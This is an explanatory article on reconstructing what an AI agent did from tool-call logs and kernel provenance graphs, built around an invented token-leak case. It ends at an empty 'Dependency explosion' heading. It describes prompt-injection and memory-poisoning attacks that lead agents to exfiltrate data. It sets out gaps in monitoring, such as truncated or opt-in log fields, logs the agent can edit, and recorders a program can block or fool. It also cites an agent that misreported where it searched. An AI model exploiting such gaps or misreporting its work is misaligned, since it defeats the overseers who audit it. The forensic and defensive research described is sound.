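# Reconstructing what an AI agent did: tool-call logs and system-level provenance

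## What is recorded when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and maintain servers, and other people use them to send email and manage calendars. An agent often has the full permissions of the person who started it, so a mistake, or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, can lead it to delete files or send private data to a stranger. Anyone who then has to work out what happened depends on whatever records the software kept.

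Two kinds of record can describe the same agent run, at very different levels of detail. The agent's own software usually keeps a log of the actions the model asked for and the results that came back. The operating system can keep a separate record of which programs ran, which files they read or wrote, and which machines they contacted. Security researchers were using operating-system records to investigate break-ins before agents became common.

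Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent edits a source file and runs `make test`, a common command for building a project and running its tests. The tests pass, and the log shows one command that succeeded. But `make test` also runs a script from an outside author's package that the project depends on. The script reads the developer's access token, a secret string that works like a password for the company's code server, and copies it into a cache file. That night, an unrelated backup job that a colleague set up months ago uploads the cache directory to a storage server that outsiders can read.

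### From the tool call down to the kernel

The model produces text and cannot run anything itself, so the program around it, the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls before the loop ends. Codex has a tool for running commands, `shell`, whose arguments include the command, the working directory and a time limit. In the invented case, the model's only part in the leak is one call to a tool like this, with `make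 test` as the command.

To carry out the call, the harness starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and ID number. Every process started this way has a parent, so the processes on a machine form a family tree. The harness starts a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and the shell starts `make`. According to the GNU manual for `make`, the program normally starts a new sub-shell for each line of the recipe it is following. Suppose the recipe for `test` has two lines, one to prepare the packages and one to run the tests. The first sub-shell starts a package manager, which starts the outside author's script. The script is then five generations below the harness, and its name does not appear in the tool call.

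To reach the disk or the network, these processes must make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ubuntu's *syscalls*, a Linux manual page, defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Linux has hundreds of them, but a handful matter most in an investigation: `fork` and `clone` create a child process, `execve` loads a new program into a process, `openat` opens a file, `read` and `write` move data, and `connect` opens a connection to another machine. The script opens and reads the token file, opens and writes the cache file, and exits. Hours later, in another branch of the family tree, the system's scheduler starts the backup job, which reads the cache file, connects to the storage server and sends the contents.

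Nobody can write out this list of calls in advance, because the model picks the commands as it goes along. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a monitoring tool for agents, gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. That instruction may lead to calls that open source code files, an `execve` that starts a compiler and another that starts Python to run tests.

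Very little of this activity is reported back to the harness. When a process ends, it returns an exit status, which is zero for success. According to manpagez's *Errors in Recipes*, a copy of another page of the GNU manual, `make` checks this status after each shell returns and moves on to the next line if it is zero. The harness collects the printed output and the final status and passes them to the model. If a script prints nothing and exits with zero, neither the output nor the status shows what it did.

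### Four layers of record

Software can make a record at several points along this path. The table lists four, with what each would hold in the invented case.

| Record | Who or what makes it | Contents for `make test` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | The harness | The developer's request, the model's messages and any available reasoning, the tool call and its result |
| Tool-call log | The harness or its instrumentation | The command, its time, the printed test results, exit status zero |
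| Application trace | Instrumented code in the agent application | Timed entries for the model request and for the shell tool |
| Kernel events | A recorder attached to the kernel | Each process start, the opening of the token file and the cache file, and, if the recorder covers the whole machine, the backup job's read and its connection |

A session transcript is the full text of one run of the agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk, partly by comparing disk images from before and after each action. They found the session transcript to be the richest single source. Each tool call has an identifier that is repeated in its result, so an investigator can match the two. For a shell command, the result may also include the duration and exit code. The model's reasoning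 is recorded less completely, because the company that provides the model decides how much of it to release. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the verbatim text. OpenClaw also writes a separate runtime log that records the start and end of each tool call, but it deletes log files older than 24 hours. An investigator who hears about a leaked token three days later may have the transcript but no runtime log to check it against.

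A tool-call log is narrower. It records the calls the agent requested and the results returned, with or without the surrounding conversation. A tool-call log for a shell is also called a command-level log.

Application traces come from ordinary software engineering. A developer adds code that records a timed entry whenever a chosen operation starts or finishes, and products such as LangSmith and Langfuse collect the entries and display them as a tree. A trace can be more detailed than a tool-call log because a developer can instrument any function in the application, and investigators sometimes need that detail. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines a failed run of GPT-Researcher, an application that gathers material and writes reports. The log recorded the agent's steps, but the analyst wanted to find the function call where the compromise began, and had to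 analyse the application's source code to link the steps to that call.

However thorough the developer is, the trace covers only instrumented code. Instrumenting the agent does not instrument the programs it runs, such as `make` or a script that came with a package.

Kernel events can be recorded without the cooperation of the program that causes them. On Linux, a recorder can use `strace`, a tool that follows a process and its descendants and logs their system calls, or eBPF, a facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. Recording at this level produces a large number of events. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran `strace` on thousands of agent sessions, each in its own container (an isolated environment on the machine), and collected about 3,500 events per session on average. A single event records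 only a small fact, such as process 4120 opening a certain file at a certain time. Investigators can learn more once software links the events into a provenance graph, whose edges show which process or file could have influenced which.

Researchers have staged cases similar to the invented one. King and colleagues describe a tool package that silently reads credentials, writes them to a hidden temporary file and posts them to an attacker, while the user gets exactly the work they asked for. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, staged the part involving an unrelated job. A script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script on the same machine later read it. The Langfuse trace of the agent did not include that later read. The team also tested two versions of its own eBPF recorder on two machines, and each version followed the file to its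 reader in all 30 runs on each machine.

That is good evidence about what is visible at each layer but weak evidence about how an investigation would go, because the team wrote the payload and knew which chain to look for. Cui and colleagues also note that Langfuse could have linked the two programs if both had passed a shared trace identifier, but the owner of a nightly backup has no reason to arrange that.

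### Requested, reported, done

"The agent ran the tests" can mean three things, which an investigator has to keep separate. In the invented case, the agent requested `make test`, the harness reported that the command finished with exit status zero and printed a list of passing tests, and the machine started a series of processes, one of which copied a secret. Nothing in the request or the harness's report indicates that a secret was copied.

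A tool-call log may also contain a request for which no process ever existed, because a harness may hold a risky call until a person approves it. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, distinguish what an integration point in the agent software reports from what an operating-system recorder observes, and neither can replace the other. A shell command in a log does not prove that the process ran, and a connection in the kernel record does not by itself identify the agent action that requested it.

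Kernel events do not record the purpose of an action. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one, because the instruction behind the file is in the conversation with the model and the monitor never collects it. This distance between low-level events and their purpose is called the semantic gap. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how, with kernel records alone, a search backwards from some harm can reach the agent's process but go no further, because a whole session, including all its exchanges with the model, appears as one node.

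What a recorder captures also depends on which processes it covers. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. By the time the script runs, the agent has exited, and the process running the script is not a descendant of the agent's process. A recorder that follows only the agent's process and its descendants therefore misses it. The backup job in the invented case is not a descendant either, so a recorder inside the agent's container, where King and colleagues placed theirs, would record the reading of the token but miss the upload.

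### The investigator's four questions

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, lists what investigators must reconstruct after an incident: the initial process, the files accessed, any data taken, and the scope of the compromise. For the leaked token, they should trace events from `make test` in the afternoon to an upload at night, and identify whatever else the script touched.

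The question *What caused it?* has several right answers. Removing the backup job, the cache file, the package's script, the model's choice of command or the developer's request would have prevented the upload. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it, and notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. If a poisoned file in the repository had contained an instruction to run `make test`, the kernel record might show that some process read the file, but only the transcript could show whether the model took the command from it.

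*What data left?* This question is urgent because the company must cancel the token before someone uses it. Moving data out of a system without permission is called exfiltration. Here it happened in two steps, hours apart, in processes with no common ancestor near the agent. The developer needs to learn that the cache file contained the token, but a list of files opened and machines contacted can only strongly suggest this.

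*Who is responsible?* The developer, the agent's operator, the package's author and the colleague with the backup job all contributed to the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, treats the identity behind each tool call as important evidence because it helps show whether the cause was badly managed identities or someone getting around the access controls. This evidence is less useful if the agent used the developer's own account, as many coding agents do, because the process that read the token then carries the developer's account name. Gruber and Hilgert place attribution last in an investigation and call it interpretive, since it consists of reasoning about evidence already collected. Wong and Chen warn that when several agents work on a machine at once, a wrong attribution can do more damage than admitting the answer is unknown, because it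 blames one agent for what another did.

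## What can a log of tool calls prove?

After the token leak in the invented case, an investigator would probably start with the tool-call log, because many agent products can already produce one. How much it contains depends largely on settings chosen before the incident.

### What the logs contain

Many of these logs follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each timed entry in an OpenTelemetry trace is called a span. A span has named attributes and can contain other spans, so the span for a user's request can contain one for each tool the agent used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called `execute_tool`, which must include the name of the operation and should include the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so software records them only if someone enables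 them.

This default is reasonable because prompts, arguments and outputs can be large and can contain private data. But a log that followed it would record `make test` as a 42-second span named `execute_tool shell`, without the command.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists revisions in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. One renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider, and another added a span for retrieving documents. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. An investigator searching logs from several products may therefore have to look for the same field under several names.

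Commercial tracing products record more of the conversation. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog store the model's inputs and outputs, token counts and delays alongside the tool calls. Coding agents also produce their own logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send events to a server of the customer's choice, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. Elastic, a software company whose engineers use Claude Code, has described monitoring the agent through these events.

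### One record, field by field

When a tool finishes, Claude Code emits an event called `tool_result`. The table shows the main fields, with invented values for `make test`.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `event.timestamp` | 2026-11-12T14:03:27Z | When the event occurred |
| `session.id` | 7d0f… | The session |
| `prompt.id` | 5c1e… | Shared by all events that followed the same user prompt |
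| `tool_name` | Bash | The tool, here a shell |
| `tool_use_id` | toolu_01… | Identifies this call and matches an entry in the transcript |
| `success` | true | The tool reported no failure |
| `duration_ms` | 41870 | Running time in milliseconds |
| `decision_source` | user_temporary | A person approved this call once |
| `tool_input_size_bytes` | 58 | Size of the arguments |
| `tool_result_size_bytes` | 1932 | Size of the returned result |
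| `tool_parameters` | full_command: make test | Present only if an administrator or user turns on tool details |
| `tool_input` | The arguments as structured text | Present under the same setting; long values are cut |

The event records the size of the result but not its text. A separate setting adds the output of some tools to a span, up to 60 kilobytes by default. The setting requires a tracing feature that is in beta and off by default. Claude Code writes the output to the span only when a call returns successfully, although the error message from a failed call can appear in the `tool_result` event.

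The approval field can also be ambiguous. If the developer had chosen "don't ask again" for this command on an earlier day, an interactive session would record the source as `config`. Claude Code uses the same value for company policy, tools it treats as safe and some failed permission requests, and the event does not show which applied.

### Where the log is the best evidence

With the optional fields turned on, a tool-call log links an action to the request that led to it. An investigator can filter by `prompt.id` to get the developer's prompt and every model request and tool result that followed. If the agent handed work to a second agent, the trace nests the second agent's calls under the call that started that agent. Claude Code also records calls that the user rejected, which a kernel recorder cannot do.

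Logs record reasoning less completely. Claude Code's event for model replies leaves out the model's thinking, and even the optional copies of full requests and responses redact extended thinking.

The log is most valuable when the agent acts only through remote services. Suppose the agent had emailed the token instead of running a script. The developer's kernel could record a connection to the mail provider and the amount of data sent, but encryption would normally hide the message. The arguments of the tool call would contain the recipient and the text. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) used such arguments in experiments with email agents, counting an attack as successful if the agent called the email tool with a recipient outside an approved list. Such an entry is strong evidence of what the agent sent to the service, but an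 investigator would need the mail provider's records to check whether the message arrived.

How much logs help an auditor is partly a matter of judgement. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated kinds of record against six audit questions. They gave plain logging partial credit on three: where a risk entered the system, whether it persisted, and what harm resulted. They gave it no credit on why the agent took a dangerous action. Tracing got partial credit on all six questions. Only the team's own system, Agent-BOM, got full credit on all six, so the ratings are better read as an argument for their design than as a measurement. A log that includes prompts and model outputs would also help explain why the agent acted better than a bare list of events would.

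### Omission, declaration and integrity

A tool-call log can mislead an investigator if it omits an action, records a request that differs from what ran, or has been altered.

The main problem in the invented case is omission, because the log stops at the shell command. Instrumenting the package's script would not fix this by itself, since Claude Code does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts. Even a program with its own OpenTelemetry code sends nothing to the company's server unless somebody configures it separately.

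The harness can also fail to record some of its own activity. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a review tool for Codex that uses hooks, which run outside code at set moments such as before and after a tool call. The tool treats a copy of the transcript as the authoritative record because hooks may not intercept every tool. Logs can also omit part of a recorded call. Claude Code cuts any value in `tool_input` that is longer than 512 characters, so when an agent writes a long script to disk, this field may hold only part of it.

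Declaration is a different problem, in which the entry exists but records what some software or model reported. Claude Code allows a permission check to rewrite a command before it runs. The approval event and the result event can then contain different commands, so an investigator who has only the approval event may report a command that never ran. Even an accurately recorded command can reveal little about what ran. `make test` runs whatever the project's build file specified at the time, and someone may have edited the file since.

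An agent's account of its own work is weaker evidence still. Vispute and Kadam, at Oracle, give the example of an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its logged tool call specified Ashburn. Logged reasoning reliably shows what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence of why the model acted, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. For this reason, the survey by Wang and colleagues classes a link taken from the model's stated reasons as "declared".

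A log's integrity depends on who can change it. A coding agent's commands often run under the same user account as the harness, so they may be able to edit or delete a transcript on the local disk. Sending each event to another machine protects the events already sent, but later ones may still be at risk. Coding agents routinely edit files in repositories. According to Anthropic's guide, a settings file there cannot redirect Claude Code's telemetry, but it can turn off a type of telemetry unless the same setting is fixed elsewhere, for example by an administrator.

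Few designers seem to have worked on making later changes to a log detectable. Wang and colleagues compared observability and provenance systems and found no mention, in the systems' descriptions, of signing or any other protection that would reveal such changes. Without such protection, they write, a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. Some of the systems may have protections that their papers omit.

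### Order is not dependence

Even a complete, accurate and unaltered log may not establish that one action led to another. Leong makes this point formally, using attacks on an agent's memory. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent saves the instruction to its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and emails data to the attacker.

Leong represents a session as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as storing a fact, retrieving one or sending an email. Each node also has a time and a label for whether the operation produces a logged tool call. An edge from one node to another means that the second operation used the output of the first. The log contains the operations that produce logged tool calls and their times, but none of the edges.

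Two different sessions can therefore produce the same log. For example, the agent might call `recall_fact`, then `draft_email`, then `send_email` in both. In one session, the recalled fact is the attacker's instruction. In the other, the recalled fact is harmless, and the instruction came from text that the surrounding software inserted into the prompt. If *L* maps a graph to its log, then *L*(*G*₁) = *L*(*G*₂) even though *G*₁ and *G*₂ differ, so no analysis of the log alone can tell the two graphs apart.

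Leong separates two claims that are easy to confuse, coverage and identification. The coverage claim is that if every route from the stored instruction to the email passes through a logged retrieval, a successful attack must leave a retrieval in the log before the email. This does not establish identification, which means knowing that a particular retrieval supplied the instruction.

The experiments fit this account. When the agent could get the instruction only through a logged retrieval, the retrieval came first in all 289 successful attacks, across 87 scenario configurations. Leong concedes that this result is nearly true by definition. When the software inserted the instruction directly, the log held no retrieval of it. In 12 of 40 successful attacks of this kind, the agent had recalled unrelated facts before sending, so a reader of the log could infer a connection that did not exist.

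Ordinary work produces the same sequence, since people often ask an agent to look something up and then email someone. A rule that flagged every retrieval followed by an email raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would indicate real attacks. An earlier version of the paper recommended the rule as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice after these tests.

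The result applies to logs that contain only the names, order and times of operations. If a log also records each call's arguments and results, an investigator can check whether the address returned by `recall_fact` is the one passed to `send_email`. Leong ran this kind of check on a group of attacks in which the agent saved information before sending it, and confirmed that all 37 attacks flagged as successful had written the attacker's text to memory. The check needs the argument and result fields, which OpenTelemetry makes optional.

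### Inferring the missing links

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that automates such matching to turn a finished log into a dependency graph. The program first collects identifying strings, such as filenames, web addresses and storage IDs, from each tool's response. If one of these strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the program adds an edge from the earlier output to that call. For example, it links a call that returns `summary.csv` to a later call that takes that filename as input.

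Next the program looks for weaker clues, such as a shared value or the name of a table column, and stores them as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph. The program accepts a change only if the change refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. Exact matches, candidates and the model's edits stay labelled, so a reader can discount the less certain ones.

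The evidence that this works is thin so far. Wu and colleagues marked the true dependencies in 10 logs by hand, 234 edges in all. They call their preliminary results promising but give no accuracy figure. In their two demonstrations, a physics calculation and an analysis of cancer data, the tools pass named or structured results to one another, which an attacker has no reason to do. An exact match can also be wrong if a program overwrote the file between the two calls.

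LEDGER, the review tool for Codex, traces a conclusion back to its supporting evidence. Its lowest layer is a direct copy of the logged records. A language model then groups the records into steps and adds labelled links, such as one showing that a command produced a file or that a test checked a change. In one case study, an agent's first script for analysing air-quality data failed because an optional software package was missing. The resulting graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final report.

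Kim and colleagues present two such case studies but don't measure how often the links are right. They warn that the model's part of the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. Their tool also gets its information about files from the text of commands and their output. For `make test`, neither the token nor the cache file appears in that text, so LEDGER and AgentTrails would have nothing to link.

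No agreed test measures how good these methods are. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the whole chain from source to outcome. They also treat dependence as something an analyst always has to infer. To establish that a tool's output changed a decision, an analyst has to track the flow of information or rerun the session without that output, and a log of a single run contains no such comparison.

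### Would better instrumentation close the gap?

These are largely faults of current logging practice that developers can fix in software they control. Leong's blind spot disappears if the software that inserts text into the prompt logs each retrieval as a separate span, and OpenTelemetry already defines a span for retrievals. An organisation can turn on logging of arguments and results, control the settings centrally and send the events to a protected server. These steps would resolve many disputes about what the model received and requested.

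A log with full content also collects whatever secrets the agent handles. If the agent prints a file of passwords, the passwords may end up in the log. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting only references to it in the spans.

Programs started by the agent are harder to cover. When tracing is active, Claude Code gives each shell command a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the current tool call. A program that reads it can attach its own spans to that call. This works well for a company's own test runner, but according to Anthropic's observability documentation, the spans appear only if the program emits them. A script written to steal a token will not emit them. The nightly backup job would not receive the variable, since the agent's shell did not start it.

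Vispute and Kadam propose checking the agent's reports against independent records. Their design adds three recorders: one between the agent and its tool servers, one that logs shell commands before they run, and one that watches the working directories for new, changed or deleted files. After each session, a separate program compares these records with the agent's account and scores how well they agree. The agent can read the recorders' logs but cannot change them. So far, Vispute and Kadam have reported only a preliminary deployment, and wider testing is still to come.

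This design would be a clear improvement in the case of the leaked token. The file watcher would report the new cache file if it lay in a watched directory, which would give the investigator a reason to look further. It would not report that the script read the token, because it records changes to files and reading a file doesn't change it. To record that step without relying on the script to log it, a recorder has to observe the script's request to the kernel to open the file.

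## How does a kernel-level provenance graph work?

A kernel recorder would capture the script opening the token file, but also thousands of other events, and the upload came twelve hours later from a different program. A provenance graph links such events. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge has a timestamp.

Investigators search the graph in two directions. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, calls the search from an attack back to the events that led to it "backward tracing" and the search for its consequences "forward tracing". It credits BackTracker, a 2003 system, as the first to use provenance to investigate break-ins.

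An investigation often needs both backward and forward tracing. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an administrator whose web server keeps connecting to an unknown machine. She traces one connection back to a compromised part of the web server, then traces forward from there and finds that the attacker also modified the program that runs the site's scripts. Stopping only the process that made the connections would have left the modified program in place.

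### From system calls to edges

To read the token, the script first calls `openat` with the file's path, and the kernel returns a small number, say 3, called a file descriptor. The script then calls `read` on descriptor 3. This second call doesn't include the path, so the software that builds the graph has to track which file each number stands for. It also has to follow `dup`, which gives an open file a second number, and `close`, which frees a number for reuse.

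For this reason, a recorder has to capture many calls that move no data. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich list 80 system calls they logged when comparing recorders. Some read, write, send or receive data. Others create or change descriptors, start processes, change a process's privileges, or change file names and permissions. They logged every argument except the data being read or written. Such a record would show that the script read the token file but would not contain the token.

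Each call that can carry information becomes an edge with a time:

| System call | Edge | What passes along it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `fork`, `clone` | Parent process → child process | The child starts with its parent's memory |
| `execve` | Program file → process | The program's code |
| `read`, `recvfrom` | File or connection → process | Incoming data |
| `write`, `sendto` | Process → file or connection | Outgoing data |

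Each arrow shows which way information flows, so a read points towards the process and a write points away from it, even though the process makes both calls. Some systems reverse the arrows. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues point each edge back in time, from a file to the process that generated it and from the process to the files it used. The graph holds the same information either way, but anyone searching it needs to know which convention it follows.

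*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) shows the construction with the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the contents of file `a` and saves the result as file `b`. When `sort` starts, the paper's system, PASS, attaches the command line, the settings the program inherited and the kernel version to the process. PASS adds a reference from the process to `a` when `sort` reads `a`, and a reference from `b` to the process when `sort` writes `b`. Anyone can later follow these references from `b` back to `a` and see the exact command that made `b`.

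Programs often pass data through a pipe, a temporary channel that can have several writers and readers. Pohly and colleagues treat each pipe as its own node, much like a file. Shared memory is harder to track, because once two processes have set it up, they can exchange data without calling the kernel. In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) therefore assume that whenever data enters or leaves either process, it may also enter or leave the shared memory.

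File names are also unreliable, since a program can write a file under one name and then rename it. Pohly and colleagues identify a file by its number within the filesystem and an identifier for the filesystem itself, so renaming the cache file would not break the chain.

### Dependence over time

An event can be written as (*u*, *v*, *t*), meaning that information could have passed from node *u* to node *v* at time *t*. Node *v* then depends on node *u* if there is a path

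*u* = *x*₀ → *x*₁ → … → *x*ₖ = *v*, with *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ ≤ … ≤ *t*ₖ,

where *t*ᵢ is the time of the edge from *x*ᵢ₋₁ to *x*ᵢ. The times may stay the same or increase along the path, but they may not decrease. Information can sit in a file for hours before anyone reads it, but it can't leave a file before it has arrived. If a program saves a report at 10:00 and first reads a secret at 10:05, the report as saved at 10:00 does not depend on that secret.

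Dependence in this sense is much weaker than what most people mean by a cause. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues were baffled to find `mount`, a program that attaches disks, in the history of files they had made with simple commands like `sort`. It appeared there because `mount` writes a list of attached disks that a standard Linux library often reads. The link was real and might interest a system designer, but it would distract someone asking why the sorted file looked wrong. The researchers eventually wrote a tool to remove such branches.

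Many systems record the order of events in the graph by giving each node versions. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues use two processes, P and Q, to explain the problem this solves. P reads file `a`, Q reads file `b`, P writes `b`, and then Q writes `a`. If each file and process is a single node, the edges form a loop, `a` → P → `b` → Q → `a`, and each file appears to be its own ancestor. But Q read `b` before P changed it. With versions, the graph records that Q read version 0 of `b` and P wrote version 1, so there is no loop.

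In CamFlow, which Pasquier and colleagues built, every flow of information into a file, process or connection creates a new version of it, so every path through the graph runs forward in time. Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRACE* that this lets an ordinary graph search exclude false links through the wrong version of a file. The new versions hold only history. PASS, for example, kept the history of an overwritten file but not its old contents.

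Creating a new version of a file for every write can make the graph very large. PASS avoided this by grouping writes, usually until the last program using the file had closed it. When a loop was about to form, PASS merged new versions of the processes involved into one node. This saved space, but the merged node no longer showed which process had supplied which data.

### Tracing the leaked token

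The table lists twelve events from the invented case, two of which are new. The script sends a usage report to the package registry, the public server that distributes the package, before it reads the token. During the night, a clean-up program overwrites the cache file. The table leaves out program files, libraries and the other files that the backup job copies.

| No. | Time | Event | Edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
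| 1 | 14:02:45 | The harness starts a shell | harness → shell |
| 2 | 14:02:46 | The shell starts `make` | shell → `make` |
| 3 | 14:02:47 | `make` starts a sub-shell | `make` → sub-shell |
| 4 | 14:02:48 | The sub-shell starts the package manager | sub-shell → package manager |
| 5 | 14:02:49 | The package manager starts the script | package manager → script |
| 6 | 14:02:50 | The script sends a usage report | script → registry connection |
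| 7 | 14:02:51 | The script reads the token file | token file → script |
| 8 | 14:02:52 | The script writes the cache file | script → cache file |
| 9 | 02:00:00 | The scheduler starts the backup job | scheduler → backup job |
| 10 | 02:00:04 | The backup job reads the cache file | cache file → backup job |
| 11 | 02:00:06 | The clean-up program overwrites the cache file | clean-up program → cache file |
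| 12 | 02:00:09 | The backup job uploads data | backup job → storage connection |

To trace backward from the upload, a program reads the log from the last event to the first. It gives each node it adds to the result a deadline, the latest time at which information entering that node could still have affected the upload. The search starts with the storage connection and a deadline of 02:00:09. The program keeps an event if the event's arrow ends at a node already in the result and the event happened no later than that node's deadline. If the arrow starts at a new node, the program adds that node to the result and sets its deadline to the time of the event.

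Event 12 ends at the storage connection, so the program adds the backup job to the result, with a deadline of 02:00:09. Event 11 ends at the cache file, which is not in the result yet, so the program skips it. Event 10 adds the cache file, with a deadline of 02:00:04, and event 9 adds the scheduler. Event 8 adds the script and event 7 adds the token file. Event 6 ends at the registry connection, which did not feed into the upload, so the program skips that too. Events 5 to 1 then add the package manager, the sub-shell, `make`, the shell and finally the harness.

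Ten of the twelve events remain. The time rule removed event 11 because the clean-up program wrote to the cache file before the upload but two seconds after the backup job had read it. A search that ignored time would list the clean-up program as a possible source of the uploaded data.

One branch of the result leads through the scheduler to the colleague who set up the backup. The other leads to the shell that the harness started, where the investigator can read the command `make test` if the recorder kept the arguments of `execve`.

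Forward tracing reverses the procedure. The program reads the log from the first event to the last and records the earliest time at which information from the token file could have reached each node. It keeps an event if its arrow starts at a node already in the result and the event happened no earlier than that node's recorded time. Starting from the token file, it keeps event 7, which reaches the script at 14:02:51. It then keeps event 8 to the cache file, event 10 to the backup job and event 12 to the storage connection.

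This time the rule removes event 6. The script contacted the registry one second before it read the token, so the usage report could not contain anything from that read. An investigator can therefore rule out the registry as a second recipient of the token, provided that the recorder was already running when the script started and captured everything the script read. Without the times, the company would have to treat the registry as a possible recipient. Many events can occur within one second, so a recorder needs precise times or a running count of events to order them reliably.

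With both results, the developer has a plausible route for the leak and a short list of places the token may have reached. The trace stops at the edge of the machine, but it can continue if the storage server also has a recorder. CamFlow identifies each network packet by fields that normally stay the same in transit, such as its addresses and sequence number, so investigators can often match the packet one machine sent with the packet another received. Equipment that rewrites addresses makes matching harder.

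### Where the recorder sits

Neither search can use an event that the recorder did not capture, and what it captures depends on where it sits.

BackTracker ran the watched system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and observed it from the software underneath. PASS put its recorder in a modified Linux kernel. *SPADE* (Gehani and Tariq, 2012) separated collecting records from storing and searching them. It can therefore combine events from the operating system with records from applications, and a search for ancestors or descendants can continue from one computer to another.

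Most current recorders on Linux use one of four methods:

| Capture point | What it observes | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `strace` | The system calls and signals of the processes it follows | Other processes, network packets and activity inside the kernel |
| Linux audit subsystem | System calls anywhere on the machine that match set rules, including failed ones | Actions the kernel starts itself; some details, such as the path of the file being written |
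| Security-module hooks | Access to files, processes and connections, at the point where the kernel decides whether to allow it | Many attempts that failed an earlier check; which system call led to the access |
| eBPF | System calls, kernel functions or security hooks, depending on where the program is attached | Whatever lies outside the chosen attachment points |

Many research systems have used the audit subsystem because it comes with Linux, but its records are incomplete. Irshad and colleagues found that they did not directly include the path of a file that a process was writing, so their software had to keep its own copy of the kernel's table of file descriptors. The records also lacked the local address of a network connection, so the team added a kernel module to supply it.

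Pohly and colleagues objected to system-call recording because the kernel does not use system calls for its own actions. When a process asks to run a script, for example, the kernel itself starts the program that interprets the script. Their system, Hi-Fi, instead used the Linux Security Modules framework, a set of hooks that the kernel calls just before it allows an access. Developers had created these hooks for access control and repeatedly checked that they covered every access. Hi-Fi also recorded processes and connections that left no file behind, which matters when malicious software only sends messages.

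Bates and colleagues built Linux Provenance Modules, a general framework for such recorders. It adds more than 170 hooks, each of which sits directly after a security hook and runs only if that security hook has allowed the action, so the record contains only authorised actions. If an agent tried to read a protected file and the kernel refused, the attempt could be important evidence of what the agent was doing, but Inam and colleagues note that recording at the security interface cannot reliably capture it.

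Keeping this software working as Linux changed was another difficulty. Two members of Pasquier's team had helped develop PASS and Linux Provenance Modules and gave up maintaining both, so the team designed CamFlow to rely on existing kernel features as far as possible. It uses security hooks for most events and a separate network hook for outgoing packets.

With eBPF, an administrator can load a recorder into a running kernel without changing the kernel's code. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compared the methods and judged eBPF the most promising. Where the recorder attaches still matters, because one attached at the entry to a system call can log the wrong file name. A program passes a file name to the kernel by giving the name's address in memory. After the recorder reads a harmless name at that address,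 another part of the program can change it before the kernel reads it, so the kernel opens a different file.

Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one argument in this way. In 96 of them, the argument is a file name or a similar reference to a file. eBPF programs attached to the security hooks resist the trick much better, because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments. They cannot always identify which system call was used, but knowing which file the script opened is more important for tracing the token.

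A more basic weakness of `strace` is that a malicious program can block it. Linux allows only one tracer per process, and the program can take that slot itself. `strace` is still useful where an investigator has no access to the host's kernel, as in some cloud services.

### Dependency explosion

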